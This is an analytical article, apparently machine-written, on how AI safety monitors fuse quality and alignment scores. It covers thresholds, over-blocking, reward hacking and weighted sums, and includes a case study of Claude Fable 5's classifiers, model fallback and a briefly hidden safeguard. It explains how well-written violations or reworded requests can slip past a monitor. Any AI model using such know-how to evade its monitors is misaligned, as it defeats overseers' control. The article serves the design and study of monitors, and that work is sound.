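# Combining a quality score and an alignment score into one decision, and how monitors that use one score fail

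## What the two scores measure and how a score becomes a decision

A large language model (LLM) writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies that offer LLMs commonly also run a monitor, or guardrail, a program that checks a user's request or the model's answer and then allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a stronger check. The monitor can often use two scores, each from 0 to 1. The quality score, *q*, measures how fluent, coherent or helpful a text is, whatever its content. The alignment score, *a*, measures how well the text follows a stated policy, such as a ban on instructions for making weapons, with 1 meaning full compliance. A fusion rule combines the two scores into one. Builders of monitors disagree about which rule to use and whether *q* belongs in the decision.

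### Where a quality score comes from

Fluency is the narrowest kind of quality. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) defines it for human raters as grammatical English without mistakes that a person would not typically make, and coherence as keeping to one thread instead of jumbling topics. An LLM judge, a language model with written grading criteria in its prompt, can also rate text. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) includes a prompt for grading coherence from 0 (disorganized, hard to follow) to 5 (a clear, logical progression), and dividing the grade by 5 gives a *q*. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, is a less expensive substitute.

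Researchers can also train a scorer. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) built one for Norwegian by giving a pretrained language model an output that yields a single number. They trained it on pairs of texts to score the better text higher. Some pairs matched learners' sentences with corrected versions, and others matched clean sentences with copies machine-translated into English and back. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then converted the raw score to a value between 0 and 1, so a raw score of 2.47 became 0.92. Where human annotators had reached a consensus on the more fluent of two answers, the scorer agreed with them in 85.5% of cases. Individual annotators agreed with their own consensus in only 83.2%, which left little room for a scorer to do better.

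Helpfulness is broader, and the usual instrument for it is a reward model: a model trained to score answers, mostly in order to steer another model's training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formulation. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that people prefer answer 1 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

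This formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change how well the model fits the preference data. A cut-off such as 0.5 therefore has no built-in meaning for this kind of reward model, and somebody has to check it against labelled examples.

Fluency and helpfulness can also come apart completely. "I can't help with that" is flawless English and no use to the person who asked.

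### Where an alignment score comes from

Many alignment scorers are trained classifiers. Those in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) end in a sigmoid, which outputs a number between 0 and 1. Other scorers are language models that write "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) and *OpenGuardrails* (2025) derive the score from the probability of the verdict's first token (a word or fragment of a word). These numbers often measure suspicion instead of compliance, in which case *a* is 1 minus the number.

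*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes two scorers. Stream Qwen3Guard 8B is a classifier, so it learned its categories in training. It covers nine, including violence, self-harm and copyright violation, and can run while the text is still being generated. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B is an LLM judge. The operator gives it a written policy at the time of use, and it reasons from that policy to a label, so a new policy requires a new prompt but no retraining.

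An alignment score is hard to interpret without knowing the policy it is based on. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents an LLM-based checker of this sort, audits the labels in existing safety datasets. One dataset labels as safe an answer that recommends cinnamon and raw eggs for regulating blood sugar. CourtGuard labels the answer unsafe because its policy forbids presenting false information as fact. The paper counts the dataset's label as an error, but the labellers may have been using a narrower policy, in which case neither label is wrong.

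A reward model can measure safety too. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Meta's chat model of the same name. They reasoned that detailed instructions for making a bomb may be helpful but are still unsafe, and that it is hard to train a single model to score both qualities. On pairs of answers from the safety test set, the safety model picked the one people preferred 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%, where chance is 50%. On the helpfulness set, the helpfulness model reached 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%. The helpfulness model was therefore nearly as accurate on safety as the safety model, which its training data helps explain, since it included safety comparisons. A helpfulness score built on human preferences can thus carry a good deal of information about safety, which a pure fluency score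 is designed not to do.

### How raters keep the two apart

The separation depends on what raters are told. Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025), in *SGM*, tested a method that damps the units inside a model that are associated with toxic output. To check whether it also damaged the writing, they had three trained annotators rate 50 outputs per model for fluency from 1 to 10. Their instructions were to "Ignore factual accuracy, toxicity, or task success" unless these directly affected readability. Separately, three annotators marked test outputs as harmful or harmless using a safety benchmark's criteria. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that answers questions about images, the rate of harmful outputs fell from about 45% to about 5%, while mean fluency fell from 7.2 to 6.9.

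Harm fell ninefold, while the model's fluency fell by three tenths of a point. But Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the 50 rated texts were harmful, so the result describes the model's average output and cannot show that its toxic answers read as well as its clean ones.

Other studies also separate quality from alignment, but they set the boundary differently. The guidelines in *Mind the Pause* (2026), a study of speech transcripts, allow a high fluency rating for a factually wrong sentence if it sounds natural. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses one LLM-judge prompt to rate fluency without considering relevance or factuality, and another to rate relevance without considering polish. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), an LLM judge agreed adequately with human raters about fluency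 but less well about whether a text had followed its instruction.

Some "quality" scores also measure other properties, including safety. Samuel and colleagues told people comparing texts for fluency to disregard accuracy, completeness and length. The LLM judge that supplied the training reward used a different prompt, which combined correctness, style, safety, reasoning and conciseness into one grade out of 10. That was sensible for their purpose, but using such a grade as *q* and combining it with an alignment score would count safety twice.

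### Three uses of a combined score

A monitor that blocks live outputs has to decide on each text separately, usually immediately, and every mistake affects someone. In training, the combined score is a reward, and the model's weights shift towards producing text that scores well, including text that exploits the scorer's errors (reward hacking). In a test, the scores are averaged over many outputs to compare models, so individual mistakes matter less, as long as they do not favour one model.

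Graders make mistakes. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade a rival safety method, it put the harmful rate at 14%, while human annotators put it at 19%, though the comparison between methods was similar. The Llama 2 team used their reward models both to train the chat model and to choose between its successive versions. A measure tends to become unreliable once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law), so they also used other judges as a check. Llama 2's margin over ChatGPT was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge than with Meta's reward models, but Llama 2 still won more than 60% of comparisons.

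Evidence that a score works for one use does not by itself show that it works for another, as tests of reward models demonstrate. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the reward model here re-ranks finished answers and is not a training objective, which makes this method closer to live filtering than to training. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected. They then used 17 reward models to train a model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The benchmark identified the weak reward models, but all the decent ones led to about the same result. When the reward model was built from a different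 base model than the one being trained, even top scorers on the benchmark often failed to help.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a matching theoretical result. A reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N selection, but it can do worse in training than a less accurate model. This is partly because training needs clear differences between the scores of different answers, and a model can rank answers correctly with scores that barely differ. None of these experiments involved a live monitor, but they give reason to doubt any argument that a fusion rule belongs in a live filter because it worked well as a reward.

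### Thresholds and the errors they produce

A monitor turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold, for example by blocking a text if *a* is below 0.5. A false positive, or over-blocking, is a harmless text that the monitor blocks, and a false negative is a violation that it lets through. *TWGuard* reports from its own deployment that false positives can substantially degrade the user's experience and add to maintenance costs.

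Recall is the share of all violations that the monitor catches. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations. Neither is much use alone. A model can reach high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content, as *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, points out. For example, at a threshold of 0.15 the Llama 2 safety model had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe, but it missed 45% of the unsafe answers. Touvron and colleagues used that threshold in training, where a miss weakens the signal the model learns from. In a live filter, the missed answers would have reached users. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that violates the policy, and falls as violations become rarer.

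*Beyond Red-Teaming* gives two ways to set the threshold, both for scores on which a high value means harm. The first maximizes the sum of recall and the share of harmless texts that pass, which gives the two error rates equal weight even if one kind of error is much worse. The second sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example. This catches every known harmful example but doesn't guarantee that new ones will be caught, and a single harmful example with an unusually low score can lower the threshold enough to flag a lot of harmless text.

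*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) gives an example of this trade-off. With a single threshold of 0.765, the system refused 4.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set designed to expose over-refusal, and answered 14.5% of the unsafe ones. Moving the threshold lowers one figure but raises the other. A stated limit on refusals may not hold either, since refusals exceeded the intended limit on prompts not used for tuning. The paper attributes this to the small number of harmless prompts, 250 in all.

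Researchers compare scorers without fixing a threshold by using AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random violation as more suspect than a random harmless text. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. AUROC does not determine where to put the threshold, and a scorer with an excellent AUROC can still block the wrong texts.

### Five responses and two single-score rules

The five responses below and their scores are invented. Quality here means overall usefulness, not just fluency, so the refusal gets a low *q*. Each rule blocks a response whose score is below 0.5.

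| Response | *q* | *a* | Quality alone | Alignment alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a good answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | allows | allows |
| B: a fluent violation | 0.95 | 0.20 | allows (missed violation) | blocks |
| C: clumsy but compliant | 0.35 | 0.95 | blocks (false positive) | allows |
| D: a bare refusal | 0.20 | 1.00 | blocks (false positive) | allows |
| E: a harmless technical answer with too low an alignment score | 0.90 | 0.45 | allows | blocks (false positive) |

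The quality score alone fails as a safety check. It passes B, the only violation, and blocks two harmless texts, so its recall is zero. The alignment score alone blocks B, so its recall is 100%, but it also blocks E, which is harmless, so its precision is 50%.

The alignment score nevertheless ranks the five perfectly. B, the only violation, has the lowest *a*, so the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.3 would allow E and still stop B. Such a threshold is easy to find with only one violation, but real traffic will also contain violations that score 0.45, and any threshold low enough to allow E would let those through.

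There are four views on how to handle E without letting B back in. The first is to keep *q* out of the decision and improve the alignment scorer or the placement of the threshold. The second is to add the two scores with weights, so that E's high quality can make up for its doubtful alignment score, though B's high quality might do the same for B. The third is to let the alignment score limit the quality score, so that good writing counts only once the text has passed the policy check, or only in proportion to how well it passed. The fourth is to treat E's alignment score of 0.45 as uncertain and have a stronger, more expensive checker review E before anyone blocks it.

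## Deciding on the alignment score alone

Text E, the harmless technical answer, has an alignment score of 0.45. The simplest response is to treat that score as wrong and improve the classifier that produced it, leaving the quality score out of the decision.

### The argument for one score

Good writing does not make a violation less harmful, and can make it more harmful. Clear, accurate instructions for growing a pathogen are more useful to an attacker than muddled ones. A rule that gives credit for helpfulness therefore gives the most credit to the violations that could do the most damage. Fluency adds less to the danger than clarity and accuracy do, but it does not excuse a violation either.

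If a monitor checks the user's request before the model answers, there is no answer to rate for quality. Rating the prose of the request instead would not reliably reveal the user's intent, because a student and a would-be poisoner can ask equally well-written questions about toxins.

A single score is also easier to audit. A reviewer who finds a wrongly blocked text only has to examine one score, one threshold and one written policy. With two scores, the same mistake could come from either scorer or from the rule that combines them, and correcting one scorer can change decisions that depended on the other.

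The main argument for deciding on the alignment score alone is that retraining the classifier corrects its mistakes better than letting the quality score override it. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, but retraining can change the scores themselves. Suppose the builders add harmless technical answers to the training data, and the new classifier gives E a score of 0.80 while B, the fluent violation, stays at 0.20. The old threshold of 0.5 then classifies both correctly. If the builders had instead let E's high quality score override its alignment score, the classifier would still misjudge technical text, and a well-written violation with an alignment score of 0.45 could also pass because of its quality score.

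Retraining, however, requires someone to decide exactly where the policy's boundary lies and collect examples on both sides of it. Users are still over-blocked until the new version is ready. A monitor with one score also has no second signal to catch what the classifier misses.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026, shows how this approach works in practice. The same underlying model is available only to a small group of vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5's extra safeguards are classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier fires, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's account of the process includes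 no quality score.

The classifier fired on almost everything in biology, as Anthropic intended. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a false positive frustrates someone with a legitimate question, while a missed violation could help someone develop a biological weapon. The company's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give such a person significant help that they could not find elsewhere. The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is legitimate. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. A sophisticated attacker can present dangerous work as research of this kind.

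Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. At the launch of Fable 5, it said it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might seek the model's help and models had become better at real scientific tasks. Anthropic could have held the model back until it had a more precise classifier, but estimated that this would have taken weeks or months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, says the company put robustness and coverage first and would work on precision afterwards.

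A simple calculation shows how unequal costs lead to broad blocking. Let *p* be the probability that a request is a violation, *F* the cost of blocking a harmless request and *M* the cost of missing a violation. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and allowing has an expected cost of *pM*, so blocking costs less when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, the monitor should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a violation. A developer that fears a catastrophe may therefore block requests that are almost certainly harmless. These numbers are invented, and a classifier's score may be a poor guide to probabilities as small as 0.1%.

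*M* also depends on the model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude Opus 5, a later model, answers biology questions without falling back because it is weaker than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that worry the company most. The more capable Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic thus made the check stricter because the model was more capable. If a helpful answer could offset a bad alignment score, greater capability would loosen the check instead.

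### Fallback as a milder penalty

Switching to a weaker model lowers *F*. Anthropic called an answer from Opus 4.8 a far better experience than a refusal, and someone with an everyday question may hardly notice the difference between the two models. If fallback cuts the harm from a false positive to a fifth and leaves the harm from a miss unchanged, the cut-off in the calculation drops from about 0.1% to 0.02%, so a milder penalty can justify a broader classifier. Fallback only works if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability, because an attacker gets its answer too.

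The choice of fallback model has changed since the launch. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Since Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8, the change should have made a false positive less harmful to the person asking.

Fallback still has drawbacks. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and then the flagged message can trigger the classifier again because it is still in the conversation. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user did not type can trigger a block. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before any answer begins, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

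Fallback is off by default for developers who use the model through Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' software. They receive a refusal with a reason unless they turn fallback on. For developers who have not turned it on, a false positive does as much harm as it would under any monitor that simply blocks.

### How much the safeguards blocked

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The figure covers cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation together, and it includes correct blocks as well as false positives, so it is not an error rate. It is also an average over all users, so biology teachers might have seen fallbacks in nearly all of their sessions even if programmers never saw one.

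Users soon found blocks that were hard to defend. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch, though the model soon answered it normally. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

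*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tried to count such blocks. Its unnamed author sent 120 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 high-school biology questions, one of them about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. In this set-up, a block produced an error message and no substitute answer, and the author warned that one such error could halt a larger automated job.

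The probe used only the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects, and five of those subjects were in or near the areas the classifiers target. The overall rate of 36% therefore can't be taken as the rate for ordinary traffic. It also describes the classifier at one moment, and Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model. Still, the result for high-school biology is hard to explain by chance, and it fits Anthropic's statement that it had blocked almost all biology.

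Whether these blocks were errors depends on the standard. A blocked question about giraffes is a false positive if judged by harm, but a correct block under the policy Anthropic had chosen for the launch, which covered nearly the whole field. Much of the fault therefore lay in where Anthropic had drawn the boundary. A quality score would have been little help in redrawing it, because an exam question about natural selection and a request for help with a dangerous virus can be equally well written.

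### What the blocks did to benchmark scores

The safeguards also made it difficult for outsiders to measure Fable 5's capabilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that testers had to either count the answers Opus 4.8 gave in Fable 5's place or count refusals as failures. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, published both versions. The choice hardly affected Fable 5's score on the overall index, which was 75.14% with fallback answers counted and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

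The overall index barely reflects a safeguard that lost Fable 5 more than a third of the points available on the science test, much as the figure of under 5% of sessions can obscure the effect on biologists. The two GPQA scores also independently support the claim that fallback is a milder penalty than refusal. They differ by about 38 percentage points because Opus 4.8 correctly answered questions that the safeguards had stopped Fable 5 from answering. On exam questions, at least, fallback recovered most of the points that refusals would have lost. Original research is a harder case because researchers may need abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

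Artificial Analysis, which publishes a composite index of model performance, recorded fallbacks to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of its tasks and counted the substitute answers, so Fable 5's first-place score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long multi-step tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, sometimes handing over to Opus 4.8 halfway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 contributed. Fallback may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks that triggered the classifiers may also have been harder.

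Such scores measure the model, the classifiers and the fallback model together. A customer deciding whether to buy access may want that combined score, but a researcher who wants to know what the underlying model could do without its safeguards needs a score for that model alone. Outsiders could not obtain one because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public. Anthropic can also retune the classifiers at any time, so a combined score can go out of date even if the model stays the same.

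### The hidden safeguard on AI development

At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards gave users no notice. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card passage about it, which Anthropic has since replaced. The safeguard applied to requests for help with frontier LLM development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran (steering vectors), or making small trained changes to its weights.

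Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Press reports repeated the 0.03%, which is easy to confuse with the figure of under 5%. The 0.03% is the share of traffic affected by the hidden safeguard alone, while the figure of under 5% is the share of sessions affected by the safeguards that led to a visible fallback.

Anthropic's system card still gives the company's stated worry, that Fable 5 might speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but who lack comparable safeguards. Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, calling it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research. According to Understanding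 AI, other critics feared that hidden limits would prevent academics from benchmarking the model.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the launch. Requests that trigger the safeguard now fall back visibly to an Opus model, and the API returns a reason for a refusal. Anthropic apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff," but it kept the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic defended the continuing downgrades partly on national security grounds, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their AI chips.

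The trade-off was between visibility and precision. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time. A hidden safeguard gives an attacker no signal to work with, so Anthropic could target it more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

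The episode shows that a single score is easy to audit only if the decisions based on it are visible. A user who receives a quietly weakened answer cannot tell a false positive from an ordinary poor answer, so the user has nothing to report and the developer misses examples it could use in retraining. A safeguard with few false positives may still be hard to correct if nobody outside the company can find them.

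### The August retraining

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a new version of the biology classifier. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and included detailed descriptions of harmless uses. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products.

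Users can now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach them biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors can get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

The announcement also explains why some over-blocking will continue. Anthropic divides biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. It blocks the first two groups and deliberately blocks some "very likely harmless" requests, a band it calls the safety margin. The margin protects against small classifier errors and against attackers who reword a dangerous request to look slightly more innocent. The margin was very wide at launch, and the update narrowed it.

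If real violations rarely score above 0.30 and the developer sets the threshold at 0.50, then E, at 0.45, falls inside the margin. Blocking E is a false positive, but the monitor is working as intended, because it is meant to block a disguised violation with the same score. Retraining can reduce these false positives by moving harmless texts out of the margin. Lowering the threshold also narrows the margin, but it gives up some of the protection.

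It is hard to tell from the announcement how much of the 85% reduction came from better discrimination and how much from a more permissive boundary. Anthropic says the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Anthropic also says it checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no figure for missed violations before or after the change.

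A hypothetical example shows why that figure matters. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks, ten of them for real violations, and the new one causes 150 on the same traffic. Fallbacks fall by 85% however many violations the new classifier catches. If it still catches all ten, precision rises from 1% to about 7% with no loss of safety. If it catches only five, precision still rises, to about 3%, but it misses five violations that the old one caught. By Anthropic's own reasoning about how much harm each kind of error does, those five extra misses could outweigh 850 fewer interruptions.

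Anthropic had published more evidence about misses in cybersecurity. At launch, it reported that Fable 5 had complied with none of the harmful cyberattack requests sent by an outside partner, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for getting around safeguards). In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. To show that the biology update reduced over-blocking without letting more violations through, Anthropic would need to run both versions of the classifier on the same harmful and dual-use requests, including disguised ones, and publish both recall figures.

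A new classifier can also make over-blocking worse. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after suspending it, the company acknowledged that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The August update is therefore good evidence that over-blocking can be reduced without letting good writing make up for a poor alignment score. Anthropic greatly reduced the number of fallbacks by rewriting a policy and retraining the classifier, and it does not describe using a quality score to do so. The evidence is limited, however, because the improvement took about two months and started from a classifier that blocked nearly a whole field, so there were many easy corrections to make. The requests that remain blocked are harder, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may need the same answer.

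For those requests, Anthropic is starting to use information about the user. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted organizations access to its models with looser biology safeguards, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a separate access program, developed with the US government, for the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also says it considers "account trust signals" in its work to reduce wrongful blocks for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. All of this information adds to the classifier's reading of the text, but it concerns who is asking and doesn't measure how well the text is written.

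## Adding the two scores with weights

Anthropic took about two months to retrain its biology classifier. Adding the quality score to the alignment score could change the decision on E, the harmless technical answer, much sooner, because the builders leave both scorers alone and change only how the monitor uses them. The combined score is

*S* = *w*·*q* + (1 − *w*)·*a*,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The monitor allows a text if *S* reaches a threshold *T*. At *w* = 0 it uses the alignment score alone, and at *w* = 1 the quality score alone.

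The same rule can be written as a condition on the alignment score. The monitor allows a text if

*a* ≥ (*T* − *w*·*q*) / (1 − *w*),

so the alignment score that a text needs falls as its quality rises. At *w* = 0.5, an extra 0.10 of quality makes up for 0.10 of alignment. At *w* = 0.7, it makes up for about 0.23.

### Putting both scores on one scale

A weight of 0.5 gives the scores equal influence only if they vary by similar amounts. If nearly every text has a quality score between 0.85 and 0.95 while alignment scores range from 0 to 1, the alignment score will determine almost every decision.

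Wang, Kinnunen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting and Improving Scoring Fusion for Spoofing-aware Speaker Verification*, measured the effect of rescaling scores before adding them. Their system should accept a recording only if it is the claimed person's voice and is not synthetic. One score measures how well the voice matches a reference recording, and the other measures signs of synthetic speech. Adding the raw scores gave an error rate of 20.46%, measured at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. The synthetic-speech score had a much wider range and dominated the sum. Rescaling both scores first cut the error rate to 2.73%.

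One way to rescale scores is with quantiles. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rates how dangerous it is for an AI agent to run a skill, an installable tool for jobs such as reading files or sending messages. Its static score rates what the skill could do in general, and its contextual score rates the particular call, given the user's request and what the agent has done so far. For each score, *STARS* maps the 5th and 95th percentiles on validation data to 0 and 1 and clips anything beyond. These percentiles were about 0.10 and 0.40 for the static score and 0 and 0.32 for the contextual score, so a raw value of 0.16 becomes 0.19 on the static scale and 0.50 on the contextual one.

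Clipping could make it harder for a monitor to separate violations from harmless texts. Suppose 1% of texts are violations and they have the lowest alignment scores. The violations and the harmless texts below the 5th percentile all get a rescaled alignment of 0, so the sum ranks them by quality alone.

Log-odds keep those differences. The log-odds of a score *s* is ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), which is 0 for a score of 0.50, about 2.2 for 0.90 and about 4.6 for 0.99. A score of exactly 1, like D's alignment score, would have infinite log-odds, so builders must keep scores slightly above 0 and below 1. They can then use labelled data to fit a shift and a stretch for each score. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) does this for forensic authorship analysis, which assesses whether two texts have the same author, and fits the weights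 for its several scores in the same step.

### Fitting the weight and resetting the threshold

Builders choose *w* on labelled texts that neither scorer saw in training, because a scorer usually looks more reliable on its own training data than it is on new text. The simplest method is to try a grid of weights and keep the best. Zhang and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 with various thresholds, for 2,940 combinations. Logistic regression, used in the authorship study, instead finds the coefficients that make the observed labels most probable. Weights can also be based on each scorer's performance on other data. *OutSafe-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for offensive content, uses five LLM judges and weights each by its accuracy on separate safety benchmarks.

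The sum needs its own threshold. If the monitor applied the old threshold of 0.5 to *S* at *w* = 0.5, it would allow B, the fluent violation, whose combined score is 0.575. Conformal risk control can set the new threshold with a statistical guarantee, whether the score is combined or single.

The threshold can matter more than the weight. Zhang and colleagues compared two settings that had different weights but did equally well on every ranking measure reported. On familiar kinds of attack, one setting caught 2.5% of malicious calls and blocked no harmless ones. The other, with much lower thresholds, caught 23.8% of malicious calls and blocked 15.3% of harmless ones.

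### The five responses under a weighted sum

The table gives the combined scores of the five invented responses at two weights.

| Response | *q* | *a* | *S* at *w* = 0.5 | *S* at *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a good answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| B: a fluent violation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.725 |
| C: clumsy but compliant | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.650 | 0.530 |
| D: a bare refusal | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.440 |
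| E: a harmless technical answer | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.765 |

At *w* = 0.5, a threshold of 0.59 blocks B and allows everything else, so the monitor makes no mistakes on these five. At *w* = 0.7, B scores higher than both C and D, so any threshold that blocks B also blocks them. B overtakes D at a weight of about 0.52 and C at about 0.56. A builder who set *w* at 0.5 would therefore be very close to the weight at which a well-written violation starts to outscore a plain refusal.

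The alignment score alone also separates B from the other four texts, by a gap of 0.25, so the quality score contributes less to the success at *w* = 0.5 than it appears to. At *w* = 0.5 the gap is only 0.025, and for these five texts every increase in *w* makes B harder to separate.

The sum can treat texts with the same alignment score differently, depending on their quality scores. At *w* = 0.5 and *T* = 0.59, a text with a quality score of 0.90 needs an alignment score of only 0.28, while one with a quality score of 0.30 needs 0.88. A clumsy but harmless text with an alignment score of 0.80 would pass under the alignment score alone but fails under the sum. A real violation with the same scores as E, 0.90 for quality and 0.45 for alignment, also gets 0.675 and passes.

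The weighted sum cannot separate E from that violation. Allowing both makes sense only if well-written texts with an alignment score of 0.45 are violations less often than badly written texts with the same score, or if the operator values good writing enough to accept the extra risk.

### When adding is correct

Probability theory gives an exact condition for adding scores. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a text is a violation, given both scores, are

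P(violation | *a*, *q*) / P(harmless | *a*, *q*) = [P(violation) / P(harmless)] × [P(*a*, *q* | violation) / P(*a*, *q* | harmless)].

The first bracket is the prior odds, which come from the base rate. The second is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common this pair of scores is among violations than among harmless texts.

Suppose that the two scores are independent given the true label. Among violations, knowing *q* then tells you nothing about *a*, and the same holds among harmless texts. The likelihood ratio splits into one ratio for each score, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

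log-odds of a violation = log prior odds + *L*(*a*) + *L*(*q*),

where *L*(*q*) = ln [P(*q* | violation) / P(*q* | harmless)] and *L*(*a*) is defined in the same way. Under this condition, adding the log-likelihood ratios uses all the information in both scores.

If a quality score of 0.90 is equally common among violations and harmless texts, its likelihood ratio is 1 and *L*(0.90) is 0. If the same is true of every quality score, *q* drops out of the formula.

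The formula also explains when a constant weight is right. Logistic calibration, as *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) sets out, assumes that a score's log-odds follow a normal distribution in each class, with the same variance σ² in both. *L* is then a straight line with slope

(μ_violation − μ_harmless) / σ²,

where each μ is the average log-odds of the score in that class. The weight that *q* earns is proportional to the difference in average quality between violations and harmless texts. If there is no difference, the weight is zero.

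An invented example shows how much a quality score could change the probability that E is a violation. Suppose 1% of texts are violations, so the prior odds are 1 to 99, and an alignment score of 0.45 is 20 times as common among violations as among harmless texts. The probability that E is a violation is then about 17%. A quality score of 0.90 lowers this to about 9% if that score is half as common among violations as among harmless texts, leaves it at 17% if the score is equally common in both groups, and raises it to about 29% if the score is twice as common among violations, perhaps because attackers ask for polished answers.

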